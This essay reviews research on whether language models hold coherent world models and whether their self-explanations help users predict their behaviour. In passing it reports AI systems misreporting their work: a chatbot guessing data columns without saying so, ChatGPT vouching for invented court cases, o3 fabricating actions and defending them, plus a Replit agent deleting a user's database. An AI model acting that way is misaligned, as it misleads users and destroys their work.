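In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used taxi rides in Manhattan to test whether networks form a coherent model of the world. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on routes written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The networks were never given a map of the streets, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches between them. One network was trained on the shortest routes, one on nearly shortest routes that allowed for traffic, and one on random routes.

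All three networks gave valid directions for 96 to 99 per cent of new trips, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. But a program can make legal moves with little information about its world. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

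The researchers therefore used a stricter test, on which a perfect score is 1. If two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different streets, the same onward routes are open to both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same routes for each. The researchers also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely.

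| Routes used in training | Same-corner score | Valid trips, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

Finally, they reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 trips from the network trained on random routes. Their method used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a trip required it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. To check whether a few errors could have caused this, they added random errors to correct trips at the network's error rate. The map from those trips looked much more like Manhattan.

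The same study found similar problems in language models given puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set but not the other, and it scored only 0.21 on the equivalent of the same-corner test. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 (110B), scored 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well do better.

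### The map inside the network

A network that gives directions with an impossible turn may have learned a bad map, or it may have learned a good map but tracked its location incorrectly. Vafa and colleagues' tests could not distinguish these explanations because they used only the network's outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the network trained on random routes and found a largely accurate map.

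The researchers first averaged the network's internal activity at each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for it. From these patterns, they could identify the taxi's current position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. To check that the network used the patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with that of another intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position in more than half the trials. The network also represented the streets, though less accurately. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and gave the network a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection strengthened the most in 76.6 per cent of cases.

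The network made mistakes because it stored thousands of these patterns in a small space, where they overlapped. The correct pattern was normally much stronger than the others. But its signal weakened when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, a combination that almost never occurred in training. A pattern for the wrong intersection could then outweigh the correct one, and the network would propose a turn that was legal at that intersection but not where the taxi was.

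This also changes the meaning of the same-corner test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the network had located both taxis at the correct corner every time, including in the 94 pairs on which it failed the test. It failed those because the continuations led into long, unusual trips on which it later lost track of its location.

When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of ordinary trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. But success on trips with detours rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, which removed about a quarter of the failures, and the same-corner score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Either the repair was too crude or the network had problems other than losing track of its position.

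Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion still looks right for the two networks trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. Training data therefore seem to matter a great deal. The shape of the network matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from more layers, and Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower network with 48 layers completed 77.5 per cent of trips with detours.

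The new account of the random-route network helps users more than the impossible reconstructed map does. It gives them a short and truthful explanation, which is that the network has learned the streets but may fail to track its position on long, roundabout trips. Users then know when to check the directions. Someone who saw only the map might conclude that the directions followed no sensible principle.

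### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers are consistent with one another. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word did not rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

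Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. When deciding whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, which is a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where guessing would give 1.

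Failures like these can mislead users. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, which is why a short exam can test them. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, and will also give the wrong definition. A user who expects the same consistency from a language model will assume that if it defines a concept correctly, its examples will be correct too. Checking more answers may not help much. When the researchers also required a model to classify several examples correctly, it did only modestly better on further examples.

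A model could fail in this way because it consistently misunderstood the concept, or because it had conflicting versions of it. To find out which, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether that text was an example. The table shows how often the two answers conflicted, after undoing the researchers' scaling.

| Model | Contradicted itself |
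|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% |

The researchers conclude that models' failures reflect incoherent concepts. That conclusion fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which hardly ever contradicted itself on this test but still failed 39 per cent of the tasks that involved producing an example and 52 per cent of those that involved editing one. DeepSeek-R1's errors look more like consistent misunderstandings, which a user might be able to learn. Like many later models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were trained to reason at length before answering, so GPT-4o's result is probably a poor guide to the models people use in 2026.

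Some of the models' failures may also come from an ordinary lack of skill. Many people can define iambic pentameter but cannot write a good line of it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but scores from people who took the same test would be stronger evidence.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

An answer can also change when a user asks the same question twice. Hägele and colleagues, who separated this variance from errors that stay the same (bias), usually made at least 30 attempts at each question. They define error-incoherence, the random share of a model's error, as:

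Error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10. Its error-incoherence is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. A new model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 8, so its error-incoherence is 8 ÷ 12, or 67 per cent. The new model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but a larger share of its errors will be hard to predict. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean a model has become more erratic overall.

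The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. This suggests that the rise in error-incoherence with longer reasoning is not only due to hard questions, which tend to need more reasoning. It is still unclear whether long reasoning causes the inconsistency, because a model might reason for longer on attempts where it has already started to go wrong.

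Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Part of what Hägele and colleagues count as variance may follow a pattern. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they put different worked examples before the question on each attempt. If a model reacted to those examples in a regular way, its answers would change for a discoverable reason. The measure also requires a correct answer for comparison, so it is hard to apply to opinions or preferences. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured only how much the answers varied. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected. This is evidence against a stable preference on that matter,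 but a single example is weak evidence about the model's preferences in general.

Users can reduce the random part of the error by combining several attempts. In a test with o4-mini, averaging the answers divided the variance by the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. Averaging four answers from the hypothetical new model would cut its variance from 8 to 2, and its error-incoherence from 67 to 33 per cent. But this only works when the attempts themselves do no harm, so it would not have been an option with the Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database.

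### Separate mechanisms

Even a model that always gives the same answer may not be unified inside. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude uses different, unconnected mechanisms to state that bananas are yellow and to judge that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that recommends pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17, where it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks.

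The finding shows how contradictions could arise but doesn't measure how often they do. Claude's two mechanisms were trained on much the same text and presumably give consistent answers about bananas nearly every time. Separate mechanisms can work together consistently, as the tank agent's six networks did. Batson's comparison with a book may also overstate how separate the mechanisms are, because later work at Anthropic found that some of Claude's mechanisms share information.

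### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that make Claude more likely to use a particular word, immediately or later in the text. They estimated each pattern's average effect over 1,000 texts. They call the set of patterns the J-space and compare it to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists think makes information available to many parts of the brain at once.

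In one experiment, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the network, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They tried similar replacements on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as expected in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

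Another experiment tested whether Claude uses the same copy of a fact for different tasks. The researchers asked it about the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and replaced its pattern for "France" with the one for "China". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that all four answers changed to the correct ones for China. Anthropic argues that if Claude had stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the change would have affected at most one answer.

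This is good evidence of sharing, but countries gave the strongest results. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. Results were worst for numbers, perhaps because Claude handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the method fails to find the patterns it uses for them.

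Another experiment shows how Claude can have both a shared workspace and separate mechanisms. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

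Claude therefore used information about the language in at least two ways, and only one of them depended on the workspace. In normal use, both would have led to Spanish, so the contradiction appeared only when the researchers interfered with one of them. Separate mechanisms may matter little to users until something unusual affects only one.

The workspace accounts for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Claude seems most unified when it combines facts in several steps, and less so when it continues a text or recalls a simple fact.

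Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several exchanges with one of the researchers, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explanation of the method published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Outsiders would need to repeat the larger experiments on other companies' models before anyone could say that language models in general have such a workspace.

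### Fractured understanding

The philosopher David Freeborn's account of understanding would fit these mixed results. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), he argues that an AI understands something about the world if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is reliably connected to what it represents, and supports good predictions. Such understanding comes in degrees, but a system that has only memorised its training data has none, because its model is no more compact than a list of the cases.

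Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often understand things in this sense, but that their understanding is usually fragmented, which he calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. The concepts inside a network often do not match the natural variables of its subject, such as mass or force in physics. The network does not explicitly derive complicated facts from more basic ones. Its ability is spread over many fragments that each work well in one area, with few general principles connecting them.

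He illustrates this with the mathematics of a common type of network, which divides its inputs into regions and applies a simple linear rule in each. He trained a small network of this type to reproduce a smooth landscape with a hill and a crater. It produced a surface of many flat pieces, like a cut gemstone, that closely matched the landscape. But the network does not contain the short formula that generated the landscape.

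This picture resembles earlier findings, such as models using rules of thumb for orbits instead of Newton's laws. Beckmann and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which models tended to lump together situations that allowed the same next moves. In the taxi network, they found that this grouping was partly useful. When the network mistook one intersection for another, the two often allowed the same turns, so the mistake did no immediate harm. The network had an accurate map alongside this grouping.

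The taxi network trained on random routes is therefore less fractured than the hypothesis would suggest, since its internal patterns correspond closely to real intersections. The networks trained on shortest routes fit the hypothesis better. Freeborn does not apply the hypothesis to large language models. He thinks researchers would first have to ask whether these models understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world. The hypothesis is a plausible description of chatbots, but it has not yet been tested on them.

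### How to explain a patchwork

The forum post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* argues that language models do contain models of the world, but that these are "a bunch of fragments" and that the AI switches between them without warning. Even if a language model is a patchwork like this, an explanation can still describe it truthfully by stating what each part does and when the model uses it.

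People do this too. In the post's example, nobody chooses a restaurant by simulating it at the level of quantum physics. A biologist thinks about hormones with one set of rules and about chemistry with another. People also switch in less rational ways, for example by answering whether a plan is desirable when asked whether it is possible. We still understand our friends fairly well, partly because we learn when they switch. A man may be careful with facts at work but too optimistic about his football team, and people who know him allow for this.

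However, Mancoridis and colleagues' work suggests that human inconsistency is easier to learn than that of language models because it takes a small number of familiar forms. We have also had a lifetime of practice with it. A person who correctly explains a rhyme scheme, breaks it, and then calmly agrees that he has broken it would puzzle most of us. Language models may be no more fragmented than we are but are divided in places we do not expect.

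How much a patchwork harms a user's predictions depends on two things. If the user knows what each part would answer, but not always which part the model will use, then:

Share of wrong predictions = share of questions on which the parts disagree × chance of expecting the wrong part

A hypothetical travel assistant answers questions about museum opening hours. One part of its network has learned the hours from French websites and another from English ones, and they disagree on 10 per cent of museums. If the assistant uses the French part whenever someone asks in French, one extra sentence of explanation lets a user predict every answer. If it picks a part at random each time, no explanation can tell the user which answer to expect for those museums, but he will mispredict only 5 per cent of all answers (0.10 × 0.5). If the parts disagreed on 60 per cent of museums, he would mispredict 30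 per cent.

If a language model has many parts, a full description of it may be too long for anyone to learn. The user's difficulty would then be complexity, and a good summary or a lookup tool might help. The difficulty would also be a form of opacity if the choice between parts depended in a regular way on something the user could not see, such as the exact wording of hidden instructions. Researchers who found the cause could explain it to the user, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network's failures on long trips.

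Incoherence would rule out a detailed explanation altogether only if four conditions held. The parts would have to disagree often on questions that matter to the user. Any description that told the user which answer to expect would have to be almost as long as a list of cases. The user would have to need more than a general warning such as "it is wrong about one time in five", which would still be true. And the user would have to be unable to remove the inconsistency in another way, such as by averaging several answers.

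Of the systems in these studies, agents that take many actions in a row come closest to meeting all of these conditions. Hägele and colleagues found that a growing share of these agents' errors differed between attempts, and users often cannot undo an agent's action and try again. But the result concerns only the agents' errors. An agent that completes 95 per cent of its tasks correctly is fairly predictable, even if its failures in the other 5 per cent are random.

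## Whether language models' accounts of themselves help users

Few users of a language model can look inside it, so most learn about it from its answers and its self-explanations, which are its statements of why it gave an answer. A self-explanation could help users even if the network is a patchwork of mechanisms, as long as it helps them predict what the model will do next. It could also mislead them, since people may believe a fluent and sensible explanation whether or not it is true.

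### What users expect a chatbot to do

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for users' false beliefs in the logs of a free chat service that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The service could read and write text but could not open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations. The researchers used language models to search 11,429 conversations containing Python code, looking for requests that assumed an ability the service lacked. They then checked 754 candidate conversations themselves and found at least one such request in 450.

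| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can read web pages | 221 |
| It works out sums like a calculator | 85 |
| It can run a program | 84 |
| It can produce a picture or other non-text output | 62 |
| It remembers an earlier conversation | 8 |
| It can use the user's own computer | 7 |
| It knows about things that happened after its training | 6 |
| It obeys a command to clear the conversation | 5 |

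Some of these users may have known the request was unlikely to work and tried it anyway. Many chatbots have since gained these abilities, so the same request might be reasonable today. But products that look alike still differ in what they can do, and users need some way to find out.

The chatbot's replies often didn't help users. It explicitly stated that it couldn't access web pages in only about a quarter of the conversations about them. One user gave it the address of a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse the data. The chatbot could not open the file, so it made up some of the column names. When the program failed, it told the user to make sure those columns existed, without mentioning that it had guessed them. In another conversation, it asked a user to attach two files, but when the user asked how, it replied that it could not receive files.

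The service's limits were fixed and simple enough to describe in one sentence on the screen, so these misconceptions have little to do with disorder inside the network. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that designers tell users about such limits outside the conversation, because the chatbot's own replies about them are unreliable.

### Knowing how a writing assistant works

Telling people more about a language model does not always make them better at using it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter under time pressure with an AI that suggested sentences. The participants had little experience of such tools. Some watched a video about how to use the assistant, and others watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers planted spelling and grammatical errors in some of the suggestions to see who caught them.

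Rismani and colleagues expected people who knew how a writing assistant worked to catch more of its errors. These participants did understand the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of its flawed suggestions, and their finished letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, participants who saw a pricing model's formula were also sometimes worse at catching the model's mistakes.

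The choice of errors may also have contributed. Language models rarely make spelling mistakes, so someone who correctly understood how they work would have had little reason to check for them. These participants may have had a good mental model of language models in general but a poor one of this particular assistant, which the researchers had rigged to make such mistakes. The result also needs repeating with more people. A pilot with eight participants found the opposite, with errors in 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked and 22 per cent of those accepted by the others.

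### Sarkar's argument

If users can't rely on a general description of how language models work, they might ask the model why it gave a particular answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reply will not really be an explanation. A language model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and if a user then asks for an explanation, it produces that the same way. It doesn't consult a record of the calculations that led to the answer. Sarkar argues that without access to those calculations, the model cannot reflect them in its explanation. He thinks this also applies when a user requests the answer and the explanation together.

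Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He contrasts them with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which researchers calculate from the model's actual behaviour. He still sees a use for exoplanations, since arguments for and against an answer can help a user think about whether it is right. He wants chatbots to say that they cannot explain their own behaviour before they offer such arguments.

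The case of the lawyer Steven Schwartz shows what can happen without such a warning. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the court decisions it had invented was real. It replied that the decision was real and that he could find it in well-known legal databases. He treated this reply as a check on the first answer, although it came from the same program and had no better source.

Sarkar shows that nothing guarantees the truth of a model's self-explanation, but the explanation could still be related to how the model reaches its answers. The same network produces both, so whatever makes it give weight to a patient's age in a diagnosis might also make it mention age in the explanation. People rarely observe their own brains at work either, yet a doctor who believes that age matters will usually both take it into account and mention it.

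Sometimes, though, a model's explanation doesn't match how it answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Under that principle, the car should still have gone straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

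Both choices fit the simple rule of saving the women. If GPT-5.2 used that rule, its behaviour was orderly and its explanation was false, which supports the view that unfaithful explanations harm users. This isn't proven, because the researchers recorded only one answer to each of the two versions, and a repeat might have come out differently. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes it less likely that the pattern was due to chance.

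### Predicting the next answer

A user who believed GPT-5.2's stated principle would have predicted its second choice wrongly. Researchers use such predictions to measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one output lets someone predict the outputs for related inputs. Hase and Bansal used this kind of test for classifiers, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extended it to explanations that language models write in their own words.

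In one example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation was sensible, but it gave the reader a false mental model of GPT-4.

The researchers scored explanations by their precision:

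Precision = correct predictions ÷ questions on which the explanation allows a prediction

Suppose a user thinks of ten further questions about Casablanca. The explanation has no bearing on four of them, such as whether the city has an airport. The user can use it to predict GPT-4's answers to the other six, and five of those predictions are correct. The precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83 per cent. Chen and colleagues also measured generality, which is the variety of questions an explanation covers. The explanation "all birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly", but it leads to a wrong prediction if the model says that penguins can't fly. They found that more general explanations were neither more nor less precise.

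On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, people's predictions of the model's answers were right about 77 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4. The predictors were online workers who had passed a qualifying test, and the researchers told them to predict an answer only if it followed from the model's explanation. On a second task, in which the models chose the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 replaced the human predictors, and its predictions were right 85 to 93 per cent of the time. It made little difference whether a model wrote its reasoning before its answer or explained the answer afterwards.

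Even with GPT-4, a reader who drew the logical conclusion from an explanation was wrong nearly one time in five. But the study had no group that predicted without explanations, so we can't tell from it whether the explanations helped. People might have predicted as well from the first question and answer alone.

It does give good evidence that people cannot judge an explanation's precision by how convincing it is. Chen and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of each explanation, and these ratings had a correlation of only about 0.01 to 0.02 with precision. The ratings were not just noise, because different people's ratings correlated at nearly 0.4. Companies often train language models to produce answers people approve of, and this result suggests such training may make explanations more pleasing without making them more informative about the model.

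### Summaries and medical advice

Most people use chatbots for more than yes-or-no questions, and nobody could predict the exact wording of a longer output. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether an output contained what the explanation had led readers to expect. If GPT-4 Turbo explained that a news summary should include the key event, a quotation, a date and a figure, and its summary of another article included three of these four, the precision was 75 per cent.

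Students checked the outputs against the explanations, which is easier than predicting the outputs. Average precision was 81 to 89 per cent for news summaries but 51 to 59 per cent for medical suggestions. When GPT-4 Turbo checked a larger set, explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 also scored higher for summaries than for medical advice.

The high scores for summaries may not mean much, because nearly everyone would expect a news summary to include the main event even without an explanation. The low scores for medical advice are also uncertain, because GPT-4 Turbo first had to break each explanation into separate points, and it did this correctly for only 57 per cent of the medical explanations. Medical advice should also change when a relevant detail does. In the researchers' example, a model might suggest less intense exercise to someone with chest pain, but tell someone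 who had also started taking a caffeine supplement to stop the supplement. A user who expected the same advice in both cases would be wrong, even though the model had responded sensibly.

### More confident but hardly more accurate

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) is the most direct test of whether self-explanations help people. The 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

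The explanations raised participants' accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth call this a modest improvement, but it could easily be chance, since the margin of error is about five points either way if the answers are treated as independent. Everyone also saw the explanations second, so practice may have helped. The explanations made participants much surer of their predictions, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

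Participants' notes suggest why some explanations helped and others did not. People did well when an explanation gave a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, but struggled when the question changed a condition the explanation had not covered. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a detail that sounded relevant. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others, and concluded that GPT-4 would rate police work as dangerous.

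Hong and Roth also had two other language models make predictions. Explanations raised the average accuracy of GPT-3.5 by about 31 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15. These gains were much larger than people's, at least partly because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, and they declined less often when given explanations. In one set of questions, GPT-3.5 guessed on 57 per cent without explanations and 91 per cent with them. Its overall accuracy rose by 33 points, but its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84 to 88 per cent. People had to guess every time, so they could not improve in this way.

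The language models were also poor stand-ins for people in this study. Their predictions matched the participants' only about 60 per cent of the time, while random yes-or-no guesses would match half the time. This matters for the larger, more favourable study that followed in February, because language models made all the predictions in it.

### A gain with newer models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, including some of the strongest available at the start of 2026. The models made either-or judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. The researchers then chose a similar case from the same dataset that differed in no more than two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. Five other language models predicted how the tested model would judge this second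 case, once with the tested model's explanation of its original judgement and once without. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

A predictor that is already right 90 per cent of the time has less room to improve than one that is right 60 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved, which they call Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

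NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent. That is a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is 34.7 per cent. An NSG of 100 per cent would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG would mean that they lowered accuracy. The table shows some of the results.

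| Model that gave the explanations | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest NSG) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest NSG) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, more capable models did not reliably give better ones.

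Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too often that a small change in the case would change the judgement. Without explanations, one of them, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35 per cent of the cases where the judgement stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18 per cent. A person who already expected the judgement to stay the same might gain less. The better predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three. Mayne and colleagues report that their conclusion held when they changed the baseline and the set of predictors, but they did not test human predictors.

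Some explanations were also harmful, which the average does not show. In 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The average NSG also varied by subject, from 42.8 per cent on diabetes to 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4 per cent.

When the models estimated people's incomes, their explanations misled the predictors more often if the person's education or occupation changed, but changes in race, sex or age did not affect how often they misled. This suggests that the models were not hiding prejudices. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts.

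### Whether a model explains itself better than another can

These gains don't by themselves refute Sarkar's claim that a model has no special access to its own workings, because any sensible text about heart disease might help a predictor, even if its writer knew nothing about how the first model worked. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had made the same judgement. If Sarkar is right, the replacement should help just as much.

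| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than the replacements, even when the replacements came from a stronger model. The differences, calculated before rounding, were small but statistically clear. Some models reason at length before they answer, and their explanations might draw on that reasoning. But the Gemma models don't reason this way, and their own explanations were still better.

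Sarkar's claim that self-explanations have no privileged connection to the answer therefore seems too strong. If a chatbot told users that it could not explain its behaviour, as he proposes, it would discourage them from reading something slightly informative. But about nine-tenths of the benefit came from explanations that any competent model could have written. The rest could arise because a model consistently gives some facts more weight than others, such as chest pain over cholesterol, in both its judgements and its explanations, without observing its own calculations. This would still help users, who only need to know which facts the model gives weight to.

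### Inconsistent answers and poor explanations

If nobody could usefully explain an incoherent AI, self-explanations should not improve predictions of it. They did improve predictions of these 18 models. Either the models were coherent enough to explain, which makes the first premise of the incoherence hypothesis false of them, or explanations can help even with an incoherent AI. The contradictory answers and separate mechanisms found in other language models make the second possibility plausible, though Mayne and colleagues did not examine how orderly these models were inside. Either way, the strong form of the hypothesis does not fit the results.

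A weaker version may still hold, in which incoherence limits how much explanations can help. If a model answers "yes" to the same question 80 per cent of the time and "no" the rest, even someone who understands it completely will predict its next answer correctly only 80 per cent of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by having them answer the same questions repeatedly, then calculating the NSG of an ideal predictor that always predicted the model's most common answer.

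| Model | Actual NSG | Highest possible NSG | Lost to inconsistent answers | Lost for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 22.2 points | 42.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 9.0 points | 56.1 points |

Inconsistent answers accounted for about a third of the shortfall for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma, so most of the shortfall had other causes. These are probably the best available estimates of how much this kind of incoherence matters to someone who reads a model's explanations.

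The other losses may have occurred because the explanations left out or misdescribed something, as the opacity view would suggest, or because the predictors misread them. The models' answers may also have been consistent without following any short rule. The ideal predictor would know each of those answers, so this kind of incoherence would not lower the limit.

### Asking more than once

All these studies tested one explanation at a time, but users can ask a chatbot as many questions as they like. Chen and colleagues suggest that follow-up questions could help people build better mental models, partly by showing what a model believes about the facts its explanation left out. Mayne and colleagues also consider the chance to ask follow-up questions an advantage of self-explanations, and cite a proposal by Kim and colleagues (2025) for interpretability through conversation. This approach suits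 Jacovi and colleagues' criterion, which depends on users looking for contradictions.

However, a model's explanations can agree with one another and still be false. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the other court decisions it had given him were fake, it answered that they were real too. According to a technical report quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model often invents actions it claims to have taken, and "elaborately justifies the fabrications" when a user challenges it. Asking a model to confirm or defend its explanation may therefore produce only more text that fits the first explanation.

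Users can learn more by changing the case and predicting the answer. Someone who swapped the men and women in the car dilemma would have seen at once that GPT-5.2's stated principle did not hold. This probably works better in a new conversation, because a model that still has access to its earlier explanation may follow it more closely than it otherwise would. When Limpijankit and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo its original explanation while it wrote a new output, the output matched the explanation every time.

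One or two such tests are not enough. Chen and colleagues found a precision of roughly 80 per cent, and at that rate a user who tries five altered cases still has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no contradiction.
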